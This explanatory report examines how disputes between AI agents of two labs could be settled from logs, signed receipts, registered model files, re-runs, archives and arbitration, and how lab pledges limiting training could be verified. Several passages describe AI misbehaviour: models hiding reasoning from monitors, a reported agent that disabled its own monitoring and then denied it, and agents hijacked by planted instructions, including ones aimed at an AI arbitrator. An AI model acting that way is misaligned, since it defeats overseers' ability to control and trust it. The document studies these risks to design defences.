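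Logs can also lose entries without anyone being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted tool calls from 19 of 28 logs when the researchers ran it as released. For example, if the model issued several tool calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection.

Careful reading does not reliably detect altered logs. When Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 logs, one AI reader detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched logs. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched logs. Panels of three people detected 37% of the changes.

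The researchers got much better results with a second log outside the harness. It recorded every message to or from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and none of the 84 untouched logs was wrongly flagged as containing invented text. The outside log would also contain any secret instruction in the agent's prompt, since it records everything sent to the model.

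A second log is reliable only if whoever keeps it is honest. Dai and colleagues checked theirs against the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. Lab A could offer an arbitrator the same check if its agent used another company's model. Lab B can't, because it is its own model provider and all three copies would be on its servers. It would need an outside company to run a gateway for all its agent's messages, and that company still couldn't record what Lab B sent by another route.

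### Receipts from the services an agent calls

Sello avoids the developer's log altogether by having the services that an agent calls write the record. Suppose Lab A's agent asks Lab B's sales service for a price. In Figuera's design, the service would create a receipt like this:

1. Lab A's agent presents a signed credential that contains Lab A's public encryption key. The agent can't substitute another key without invalidating the signature.
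2. The service checks the credential and answers the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what the agent sent and received.
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only Lab A can read it, then signs the encrypted version with its own key.
5. The service publishes the signed receipt in a transparency log, which returns a proof of inclusion.

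Each published receipt is labeled with a hash of the agent's credential. To retrieve its receipts, Lab A searches the log for that label, then checks each proof and signature before decrypting the contents. In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, excluding network delays. At that speed, Lab A could check 100,000 receipts in roughly half a minute.

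These receipts are good evidence for Lab A because its opponent signed them. They contain only hashes, so Lab A also has to keep the messages.

The receipts are less useful to a regulator investigating Lab A. Figuera designed Sello to protect an agent's owner from a dishonest operator, but Lab A is both owner and operator, and it can choose which receipts to decrypt for others. The regulator could count the entries with the same label and ask about any that Lab A left out. Figuera suggests a future version that also encrypts each receipt to a regulator, so the regulator could read it without Lab A's help.

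He also describes several gaps in the current version:

- *Suppression.* An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, so its owner can't distinguish an idle agent from one that acted elsewhere. Two agents could negotiate directly and leave nothing in the log. Figuera suggests having chosen services publish a receipt every few seconds, so that a gap would be suspicious, but an operator might block those messages too.
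- *Collusion.* A service can sign a false receipt to help the agent's operator. A real purchase might also produce receipts from a payment company and a data centre, so a receipt from the seller alone would look suspicious.
- *Incomplete retrieval.* A log could return ten valid receipts when it contains twenty. Lab A could download the whole log, or ask services to publish in several logs and search all of them.
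- *No reason to join.* In May 2026, Figuera put adoption at zero and said that services had no incentive to take part. He hopes that regulators will require receipts, that payment systems will pay only services that issue them, or that customers will pay more for them.

Lab B has a reason not to take part, since its receipts could be used against it. Lab A is in a good position to insist on receipts before it buys, because it can buy from someone else. It has no such leverage over services that only Lab B's agent calls.

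### Registering the model and its instructions in advance

Lab B could make its own agent easier to investigate by hashing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the agent's instructions and memory, then registering the hashes with an outside service before trading starts. In a dispute, an expert could check that Lab B had handed over the same files. The hashes should also cover some random data, as with the agents' authorisations.

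If the agent also registered its memory after each session, the expert could see that someone had later changed $2.10 to $2.60. But the hashes prove only that the files existed. Lab B could register one set of instructions and run another. It could also train the model to follow a secret policy. The registered instructions would then look innocent, and the expert could learn nothing about the training from the hash of the weights.

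Model substitution already happens in ordinary commerce. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with the original weights. A smaller or compressed model is cheaper to run, and customers rarely notice the substitution. The paper's own test examines the distribution of a model's one-token answers to trivial questions (a token is a word or part of a word). *API-TAIL* (2026) offers another. Customers can use such tests to find out what a service is running today, but the tests can't show which model negotiated on 12 June unless someone ran one that day.

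### Running the model again

If Lab B hands over the registered files, the expert could run the model on the same messages and see whether it accepts $2.10. Identical inputs can produce different outputs because models usually choose each token partly at random, but the expert can reproduce those choices with the same random seed, the number that determines them.

Rounding causes a problem that is harder to fix. Computers round the results of their calculations, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order of the additions can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one input 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring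 token, and produced 80 different outputs.

Special software can remove most of this variation if the chip and the rest of the system stay the same. For other cases, Karvonen and colleagues propose checking the original reply token by token instead of generating a new one. The expert gives the model the text up to a certain point and computes a score for each possible next token *i*:

*z<sub>i</sub>* = *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* + *T* × *g<sub>i</sub>*

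Here *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's score for the token, *g<sub>i</sub>* is a random number that depends on the seed, and *T* sets the amount of randomness. The model should choose the token with the highest *z*. If the log contains a different token, the expert records the difference between the two tokens' *z* values.

With the correct model and seed, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. The method reliably detected heavily compressed models within 300 tokens, but needed thousands to detect subtler changes. A reply such as "We accept $2.10" is therefore far too short to show whether Lab B used a compressed model.

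Comparing a logged reply with the model's scores might expose an edited log. Suppose Lab B's log shows its agent replying "$2.60", but the model gives "$2.10" a score of 14 and "$2.60" a score of 6. Rounding wouldn't normally cause such a large gap, so Lab B would have to explain it.

Lab B could avoid this if it chose the seed afterwards. If the model outputs "$2.60" once in 100 attempts, Lab B would need to try only about 100 seeds to find one that produces that answer. The labs can prevent this by each contributing a random number to the seed before the negotiation. They also need to set the instructions in advance, because adding "never sell below $2.60" would have the same effect.

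Another version of the method saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations while it runs. This version needed only two tokens to detect that a model had been heavily compressed. But Lab B could write any reply, run the text through the correct model and save a matching fingerprint. The fingerprint would show that the model had processed the reply but wouldn't prove that the model had written it.

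Both versions require the weights, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model without the developer's cooperation. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle confirm the calculation without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a small model, or roughly 15 hours for a 20-token reply. That delay might be acceptable in a very large dispute, but labs usually use much bigger models as agents.

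A decision made by ordinary software is far easier to repeat. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, which uses fixed rules to determine whether an agent may carry out the action it proposes. The agent and the service that applied the rules both sign a receipt identifying the exact version of each rule. If Lab B's rule was "sell at $2 or more", an arbitrator can apply it to the offer of $2.10 and get the same answer every time. This shows that Lab B's rules allowed the sale, but not why the model proposed it. Lab B could also have applied different rules from the ones in the receipt if it runs the service.

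### Whether written reasoning shows what an agent meant

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the log of Lab B's agent contained "accept $2.10 now and bill them $2.60 later", that would be strong evidence of bad faith. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring such text offers an opportunity to detect an intent to misbehave, but warned that the method was imperfect and might not last.

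Monitoring AI systems appears to be getting less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems, using tests that the UK's AI Security Institute runs on new models before release. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Planning to overcharge a customer probably takes less thought than that, so a model might do it without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

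Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave explicit instructions in these tests and didn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI studied the same two abilities and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, but it called the two abilities imperfect measures of the problem.

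Asking the agent afterwards what it did isn't reliable either. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

An arbitrator should give more weight to reasoning that harms the lab that recorded it. Lab B has no obvious motive to invent a plan to overcharge Lab A, so a log that contains such a plan is probably genuine. Innocent reasoning is much weaker evidence, because Lab B could have edited the log or trained the model to write reassuring text, and the model may have left out the real reasons for its decision. Fingerprints of the model's internal calculations let an expert compare two runs, but they don't show what the model was trying to achieve.

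### An agent that has lost its memory

An archive is especially useful to an agent that can't remember the deal. Suppose Lab A's server fails on 1 July and the lab restores its purchasing agent from a backup made on 1 June. Lab B's agent then sends a bill for $26,000 and says the two agents agreed on $2.60. The restored agent doesn't remember the negotiation, and Lab A's log may have disappeared in the same failure.

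If an outside auditor keeps the countersigned agreement, the agent can check the claim in a few seconds:

1. It looks up the agreement number in the auditor's archive.
2. It verifies both labs' signatures with the public keys in the master agreement, and checks the timestamp.
3. It looks for any registered amendments to the agreement.
4. It finds a price of $2.10 and no amendment, so it offers to pay $21,000.

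The agent doesn't have to trust Lab B or its own memory. The archive also shows that the agent has already bought the hours, which could stop it from ordering another 10,000. If Lab B gives no agreement number, the agent can ask for a copy of the agreement with Lab A's signature. Without this check, a dishonest seller that heard about the failure could invent debts and see which ones the agent paid.

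The same check helps if someone has edited the agent's memory. An agent that remembers $2.60 should still follow the archive if the archive contains both signatures on $2.10 and no later amendment. If someone else has kept the messages, Sello could help the agent reconstruct its other dealings, because Lab A can retrieve the receipts even when the agent is unavailable.

The restored agent still depends on Lab A for the archive's address and the correct public keys. To deceive the agent, Lab A could supply false keys and a fake archive in which every signature passes verification. The agent could try to compare the keys with copies published elsewhere, but Lab A also controls the agent's internet connection.

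## Deciding a dispute from the record

An arbitrator is harder to deceive than the restored agent because both labs hold copies of the master agreement. The agreement lists the public keys and can name the archive, so neither lab can substitute a false key or archive without the other noticing. The arbitrator can then work through the record in a fixed order.

### The arbitrator's procedure

A failed check doesn't necessarily mean someone cheated, so the labs also need to know who has to explain it. That should usually be the lab that controls the missing evidence or relies on the defective record.

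1. *Recompute the hashes.* The arbitrator hashes the agreement, the standard terms and each agent's authorisation, then compares the results with the hashes that the labs signed. A mismatch means that this copy isn't the signed text, perhaps only because a program reordered its fields. The lab that submitted the copy must explain the difference or find the original.
2. *Check the keys at the time of signing.* The arbitrator verifies each signature with the key in the master agreement. Dogru forbids software to treat a key that arrives with a record as proof of identity, since anyone holding the record can replace that key. If a signature fails, or its outside timestamp is later than the key's revocation, the lab relying on it needs other evidence. If it passes, the key's owner has to explain why it shouldn't count.
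3. *Check inclusion and consistency.* The agreement should be in the log, and the log should extend the older roots that the labs and witnesses saved. The log's operator must explain any contradiction. If the agreement was never registered, the lab responsible for registering it must explain why, but two valid signatures still bind the labs unless they made registration a condition.
4. *Look for the other side's signature.* Without one, the record is only its author's claim, and the author has to prove acceptance in another way. The arbitrator ignores any extra signature from an unknown key. Under Dogru's rules, such a signature doesn't affect the original receipt, because otherwise anyone could spoil an honest receipt by attaching a bad signature.
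5. *Check authority.* If the deal is within the master agreement's $25,000 limit, the lab whose agent signed must show why it isn't bound. Above the limit, the other lab must show that someone approved the deal.
6. *Test completeness.* The arbitrator searches the log for every document with the agreement number, asks both labs for anything else and compares the result with payments and deliveries. A lab that can't produce a record it should have kept must explain the gap. If the explanation is poor, the arbitrator may infer that the record would have hurt that lab.
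7. *State what remains unproved.* The record might settle the price but not whether all the hours arrived, or whether the agents also talked elsewhere. The decision should list these gaps, so that nobody later cites it as proof of more than it decided.

Software can do most of the first four checks, and two arbitrators with the same files should get the same results. They could reasonably disagree about authority and completeness.

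### Lab B denies a price that both labs signed

Lab A presents the agreement at $2.10 with both signatures. The hashes match, the outside timestamp is from 12 June, and Lab B didn't revoke its key until 5 September. The log contains no amendment.

The master agreement makes Lab B liable for its key until revocation, so claiming that a thief signed would not release it from the deal. Lab B also supplied 10,000 hours under the deal it now denies. It could claim the disputed $5,000 only if it could produce Lab A's signature on a later agreement at $2.60 an hour. It can't, so Lab A owes $21,000.

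If each lab has only its own unsigned log, the result is less predictable and may depend on who holds the disputed money. Suppose Lab A has paid $21,000 and Lab B claims it is owed another $5,000. A claimant normally has to prove its case, so Lab B loses if the arbitrator finds the two logs equally believable. But if Lab B had already taken $26,000 from a prepaid account, Lab A would be the claimant, and it would lose for the same reason.

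### Lab A says its agent was hijacked

In this version, both agents signed at $2.60, and the deal is within the master agreement's $30,000 limit. Lab A admits that the signature is genuine, but says that Lab B had offered $2.10 and that malicious text then made Lab A's agent agree to the higher price.

Lab A is liable for its key, so it owes $26,000 even if the hijacking was real, unless it can show that Lab B was responsible. The $5,000 therefore turns on where the malicious text came from:

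- If the text is in a message that Lab B signed, the arbitrator could fall back on Lab B's earlier signed offer, which makes the bill $21,000.
- If it came from a website that Lab A let its agent read, Lab A pays $26,000.
- If the only copy is in Lab A's own log, Lab A also pays $26,000, because it could have added the text after the bill arrived.

Lab B might have passed on the text innocently, because someone had hijacked its agent too. The master agreement should cover this case. Making the sender responsible for its messages is simpler than asking an arbitrator to decide what Lab B knew.

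Courts are similarly wary of unsupported claims of interference. The US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the rules for federal courts, has pointed out that courts already require some proof from a party who alleges hacking (Law360, *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance on faked evidence tells judges not to accept such a claim merely because the technology exists. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, adds that judges shouldn't dismiss the claim either, and should decide it on the rest of the evidence.

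The US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has also considered a draft Rule 901(c), which appears in its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). A party who challenged an item as an AI fake would first have to offer evidence for that claim. The party presenting the item would then have to show that it was authentic. The committee hasn't approved this rule, but two labs could adopt the same sequence for claims that a signature is forged.

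### Lab B produces an amendment that Lab A never signed

Lab B accepts that the original price was $2.10 but presents an amendment, dated 20 June, that raises it to $2.60. The amendment is in the log and has Lab B's valid signature, but Lab A never countersigned it.

The amendment fails the fourth check, so it is only an offer. Registration proves that Lab B submitted it, and even a signed receipt from Lab A's agent would prove only that the amendment arrived. The outcome of the $5,000 dispute depends on whether Lab A accepted the new price in some other way, perhaps by paying an earlier invoice at $2.60 without complaint.

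The labs can rule out most of these arguments by requiring both signatures on any amendment in the master agreement. The UK Supreme Court upheld a clause of this kind in *MWB v Rock Advertising* (2018), although it left some protection for a party misled into relying on an informal change. Lab B also has a problem with authority, because the new total of $26,000 is above the usual $25,000 limit and Lab A's agent couldn't have accepted it alone.

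Even if the amendment is valid, Lab A might owe less than an extra $5,000. If Lab B had already delivered 6,000 hours by 20 June and the new price applied only to the remaining 4,000, Lab A would owe an extra $2,000.

### The legal weight of these records today

In all three versions, the arbitrator examines the evidence from scratch. A court may instead start with a presumption, which it accepts unless someone disproves it. The EU's eIDAS regulation creates presumptions for "qualified" services, whose providers a national supervisor has approved. Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 extended this system, which already covered registered delivery, to archives and ledgers.

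| Qualified service | What a court presumes |
|---|---|
| Registered delivery | The named sender sent the data, the named addressee received it, nobody changed it, and the recorded times are correct |
| Archiving | The data's integrity and origin, for as long as the provider preserves it |
| Ledger | The records are unaltered and in their correct chronological order |

If Lab B withholds its receipt, Lab A can rely on the registered delivery provider's record instead of Lab B's signature. In the first version of the dispute, the archiving presumption would require Lab B to disprove the stored agreement. A qualified ledger could show which of two amendments was registered first. None of these presumptions shows that Lab B accepted a price or that a delivery report is true.

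A court can't reject an ordinary archive or ledger merely because it is electronic or lacks qualified status. But the court doesn't have to presume anything about it, so Lab A would have to prove the archive was reliable. An InterSnap archive or a SCITT log would be treated this way unless a qualified provider ran it.

In US federal courts, Lab A first has to authenticate the record. Rule 901(a), quoted in Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), requires enough evidence to support a finding that the record is what Lab A claims it is. This is a low bar, and Lab B can still argue that the record deserves little weight. Rule 901(b)(9) lets Lab A authenticate a machine's output by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) let a qualified person certify a machine's output or a digital copy in writing, so an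 engineer at the archive could certify that a copy's hash matches the original's.

Authenticity and accuracy are easy to confuse here. A genuine usage report from Lab B can still contain the wrong number of hours. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines how federal courts have used the rule since 2020. It also discusses a memo in which the committee's reporter warned that abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine records.

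The proposed Rule 707 would set a higher standard for some machine-generated evidence. Under the version published in August 2025, output presented without an expert would have to meet the tests for expert testimony if it would count as expert testimony when given by a person. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, a bar association, argued that the rule as a whole was too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

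In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to advance proposed FRE 707 and prepared a narrower draft for further study. The new draft covers only AI, requires advance notice and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), it would be more than three years before any version could take effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

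Even if it took effect, the draft probably wouldn't apply to the signed price. Its definition of AI covers both labs' agents, but an acceptance at $2.10 is part of a deal, not an expert opinion. The draft would matter more if Lab B wanted to prove something by running its model again, or asked the court to rely on an AI system's interpretation of the logs.

### The Post Office Horizon case

Presuming that a record is correct can do great harm when one side controls it. From 1999, the UK's Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed shortfalls at branches, the Post Office told the subpostmasters to make up the difference and prosecuted many of them.

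More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, according to Mayer Brown (2025). In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that the Post Office's Horizon accounting system had bugs that could create false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could add, change or delete branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

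In *Post Office v Castleton* (2007), the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster, over a shortfall of about £26,000. The High Court held that because he had signed the accounts, he had to prove they were wrong. He had no lawyer and couldn't examine the system that produced the figures. He lost and had to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000 as well.

The two labs could create the same problem with their countersigned balances. If Lab A's agent signs whatever total Lab B's server displays each evening, the signature shows little more than that Lab A wanted to keep trading. The agent should calculate the total from its own copies of the agreements and refuse to sign if the figures differ. The master agreement should also let a lab sign under protest, so that it can dispute one charge without stopping all trade.

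Signed entries might have exposed Fujitsu's changes. If every transaction had needed a signature from a key that only the subpostmaster could use, a transaction added remotely would have failed the fourth check. The key would have needed to be on a separate device, because Fujitsu controlled the branch software. Signatures wouldn't have prevented the bugs, though. A subpostmaster could have signed a correct deposit that Horizon then counted twice.

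### What the UK has done since

Before 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales needed proof that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. According to Computer Weekly, this requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, was replaced by a presumption that computers work correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended the change.

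In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on this presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The ministry was reluctant to blame the presumption for the Horizon injustices. It attributed them to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", in a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing.

That explanation is only partly convincing. The failure to disclose was so damaging because the presumption left subpostmasters to find the faults, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have revealed them.

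In March 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed replacing the presumption with a rule that a court must be reasonably satisfied that computer evidence is reliable, unless nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that they withdrew the proposal. One of them, Lord Arbuthnot, understood from a meeting with the minister that she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He thanked her but called it an "absurdity" that the presumption would remain, and asked for changes to the civil rules too.

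The later *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, don't address the issue. They change some procedures for witnesses' video-recorded evidence but not the parts on expert and hearsay evidence.

Ministers in successive governments have worried about delays. In a speech that Parallel Parliament reproduces, Baroness Kidron quotes two of them saying that almost every case now involves computer evidence, so a change could slow prosecutions. Lord Arbuthnot replied with examples from the minister's letter to him: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal tests of some systems, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication, yet the criminal courts in all three countries still function.

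Two labs can avoid the problem by contract, without waiting for Parliament. In an English arbitration, the parties can agree on their own rules of evidence. They could presume that the outside archive's records are accurate unless someone disproves them, and make no such presumption about a log that the lab relying on it could have edited. A lab that wants to use such a log should have to show the other side the raw data, the known faults and a list of everyone who could change the log.

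### Who should judge

*An agreed auditor* is the quickest choice for a small dispute, because the auditor already has the archive and understands the record. But the labs need someone else if Lab A says the archive lost an amendment, because the auditor would be judging its own work. An auditor's decision also binds the labs only by contract, so the winner might have to sue to collect.

*An arbitrator* can issue an award that courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce under the New York Convention of 1958. The hearing is usually private, so Lab B can reveal its agent's minimum price without publishing it. Cost is the main problem. If an arbitrator charges $500 an hour, ten hours cost $5,000, which is the whole amount in dispute. An arbitrator may also need a court's help to get records from an outsider such as a payment company.

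*A court* can order outsiders to produce evidence and doesn't need both labs' consent to hear a case. However, its hearings are usually public, and it may start with presumptions the labs wouldn't have chosen. The labs should also keep their own copies of anything they submit. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a bug in the English courts' software that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

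An automated arbiter could run the mechanical checks in seconds. If the labs had put the disputed $5,000 in an account that neither could withdraw from alone, the software could release it to Lab A once it found both signatures on $2.10 and no valid amendment. Dogru more cautiously describes a package of an offer, a receipt and a delivery hash as evidence for a later human or legal process, not as an arbitration award.

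An AI model might also assess authority and completeness, but finding a neutral one could be difficult. Lab A wouldn't trust a model that Lab B had trained, and other labs may compete with both or sell to one of them. A lab could also hide instructions to the model in a document it submits, using the same kind of attack that hijacked an agent. The American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for document-only construction disputes in late 2025, with a human arbitrator to review its work. The labs could similarly have software report the results of the checks and a person decide the dispute.

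For the GPU-hours deal, the cheapest sensible arrangement is to have software run the first four checks and an auditor decide the rest within a week. Either lab could then appeal to an arbitrator, but would pay for the appeal if it lost. Disputes over, say, $100,000 could go straight to the arbitrator.

### Choosing the forum and standard in advance

After a dispute starts, each lab knows which judge and which rules would help it. If Lab B denies agreeing to a price of $2.10, it would gain nothing by accepting an auditor whose archive contains its signature on that price. If the labs choose the judge and rules before they trade, neither knows whether it will later deny a price.

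The standard of proof can also determine who wins. Suppose, in the second version of the dispute, an arbitrator thinks there is a 70% chance that Lab B planted the malicious text. Lab A wins if it only has to show that this is more likely than not, the usual standard in civil cases. It may lose if it needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard that US courts use for some accusations of fraud.

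The labs could apply the ordinary standard of proof to most questions and the higher one to a claim that a valid, promptly timestamped signature is forged. This would make it harder to deny a genuine record, but also harder to prove a forgery. The higher standard should therefore not apply if the signature first appeared after the dispute began.

These choices depend on the labs having a shared agreement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents that different organisations run under agreed rules from agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. Agents that meet on the open internet can still name an arbitrator and a standard of proof in the text they sign. If they don't, Lab A may have to establish which country's courts can hear the case before anyone looks at the signatures, and that alone could cost more than $5,000.

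## Recording agreements between AI labs

AI labs can also make promises to each other directly, for example to share safety incident reports, test each other's models or pause a training run. The signers' identity and authority are easy to prove. If two chief executives sign a promise with their company keys and announce it publicly, neither lab can plausibly deny it later, even if its rival has an unpublished attack on the signature scheme.

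Proving that a lab broke the promise is much harder. An archive can show that Lab B sent three incident reports, but not that it had only three incidents. Lab A can test Lab B's model and register the results, but Lab B might then release a different model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of such tests as a separate verification problem. A pause is even harder to verify, because a lab that keeps its promise to pause produces nothing to record.

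### A pledge to limit training

Suppose the labs sign this pledge: "Neither lab will train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations before 1 January 2029." An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 116 days.

In March 2028, a former employee of Lab B tells Lab A that Lab B has trained a model with 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The archive contains the pledge, both signatures and a report that Lab B signed in January, which gives 0.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations for its largest run. The archive contains no amendment to the pledge. The arbitrator can conclude that Lab B made the promise, that the limit still applied and that Lab B claimed to be below it.

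The archive doesn't show how many operations Lab B performed, but electricity bills or the employee's documents might. If they support the higher figure, the signed January report is also evidence against Lab B.

Lab B could also have an innocent explanation. Perhaps it used 0.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations for the initial training and 0.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> for later reinforcement learning, which it counts as a separate run. The pledge doesn't define a run, so even an arbitrator who knew every number might not be able to tell whether Lab B broke its promise.

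Arms control has had the same problem. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, but some Soviet allies turned out to have SS-23 missiles, a banned type. DeSutter (2009), who ran the US State Department's verification bureau, recalls that the US accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith, but this did not settle who "possessed" the missiles. The labs' pledge should therefore state whether later training, failed runs and the production of training data count towards the limit.

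When facts or obligations are unclear, the State Department often makes a qualified finding such as "likely violation", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). The labs should decide beforehand what happens after such a finding. For example, it could trigger an inspection, while a definite breach could release the other lab from its own promise. Lab A would have trouble calculating its financial loss, so a right to resume training may be more useful to it than a claim for damages.

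### What verification needs besides the signed text

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks. They wrote mainly about agreements between states, but the tasks also apply to the labs' pledge:

| Task | What Lab B must show | What signed records contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Check that declared training happened as described | Its largest run really used 0.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations | Hashes of the model at many points during training |
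| Check that declared training obeys the rules | The run was within the limit | The agreed definition of a run |
| Account for all use of known data centres | No other large run took place there | Signed chip logs and meter readings |
| Look for hidden data centres | It has no other large cluster | Very little |

A violator will choose the task where it is least likely to get caught, so a system's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part.

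*Replaying the training* helps with the first task. *OVIG* (2026) describes a method for customers who pay someone else to train a model. The trainer saves the model at regular intervals and publishes a commitment to the whole sequence. A random draw after publication determines which intervals of training a committee will repeat. The trainer gets paid only if every repeated interval matches, within a tolerance for rounding. If 5% of the intervals are false, repeating 60 randomly chosen intervals exposes the fraud about 95% of the time.

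However, if Lab B hid all the extra training in a single interval out of 1,000, a random sample of 60 would find it only 6% of the time. The committee should therefore also repeat any interval in which the model changed by an unusually large amount. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes recording every training step, using compact commitments to the model and the data to keep the record manageable.

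None of this reveals a second run that Lab B never declared, but *compute accounting* can help by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If Lab B's declared jobs account for only 180 million, the remaining 36 million could have supplied about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 13% of the limit. Eight such quarters would be enough for a prohibited run. Lab B might say that those chips were idle, which an inspector could check against the electricity use.

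*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another source of evidence, a record of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but this method isn't meant to find undeclared data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that violators could do forbidden research in small secret data centres and then use monitored ones for large training runs, so it suggests that inspectors review the training code and data. A secret cluster is less of a threat to a limit on compute, because Lab B would need about 32 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations with 1,000 chips.

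Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Signed records matter most for the chip security features. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, and its built-in software might prevent the owner from omitting certificates. But current chips probably aren't secure enough, and replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

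The labs could start with whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new technology. Private companies mostly cannot find hidden data centres, but the labs could at least require each other's cloud providers to sign statements of how many chip-hours they sold.

Who signs the record also matters. *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces a signed list of the model, data and settings used in a training job, but its prototype signs everything with one key that the platform manages. If Lab B ran the platform, Lab A would have to trust Lab B that the list was accurate.

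Signatures could also prevent a breach instead of recording it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes proposals under which a training run can start only after all the required parties have signed it. A lab whose signature was required might refuse to sign for a harmless run just to delay its rival, so an auditor would be a better second signer.

### Monitoring equipment on the other side's soil

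Cold War governments had to solve a similar problem for nuclear test bans. To detect underground explosions, one country would place seismometers, which measure ground movement, on the other's territory. The host country might forge the readings to hide a test. But if the monitoring country encrypted them, the host would suspect that the equipment was also transmitting secrets. Authenticating the readings with a shared key, as the labs' MAC does, wouldn't convince outsiders.

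Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, worked on this for nearly two decades. His solution, in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, combines several authentication channels, with one from each participant. With digital signatures, it would work roughly like this:

1. The instrument produces a reading and leaves it unencrypted, so that the host can see everything that goes out.
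2. The host, the monitoring country and a third party have each supplied a sealed signing unit with its own key. Each unit signs the reading and its serial number.
3. An arbiter accepts the reading only if all the signatures are valid.

Forging a reading would require every participant to collude, so each participant needs to trust only the unit it supplied. A country also can't discredit an embarrassing reading by leaking its own key, because the other signatures remain valid.

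The labs could use the same arrangement for a power meter in Lab B's data centre, with signing units from Lab A, Lab B and an auditor. Lab B then couldn't alter the readings, and Lab A couldn't invent any to accuse Lab B.

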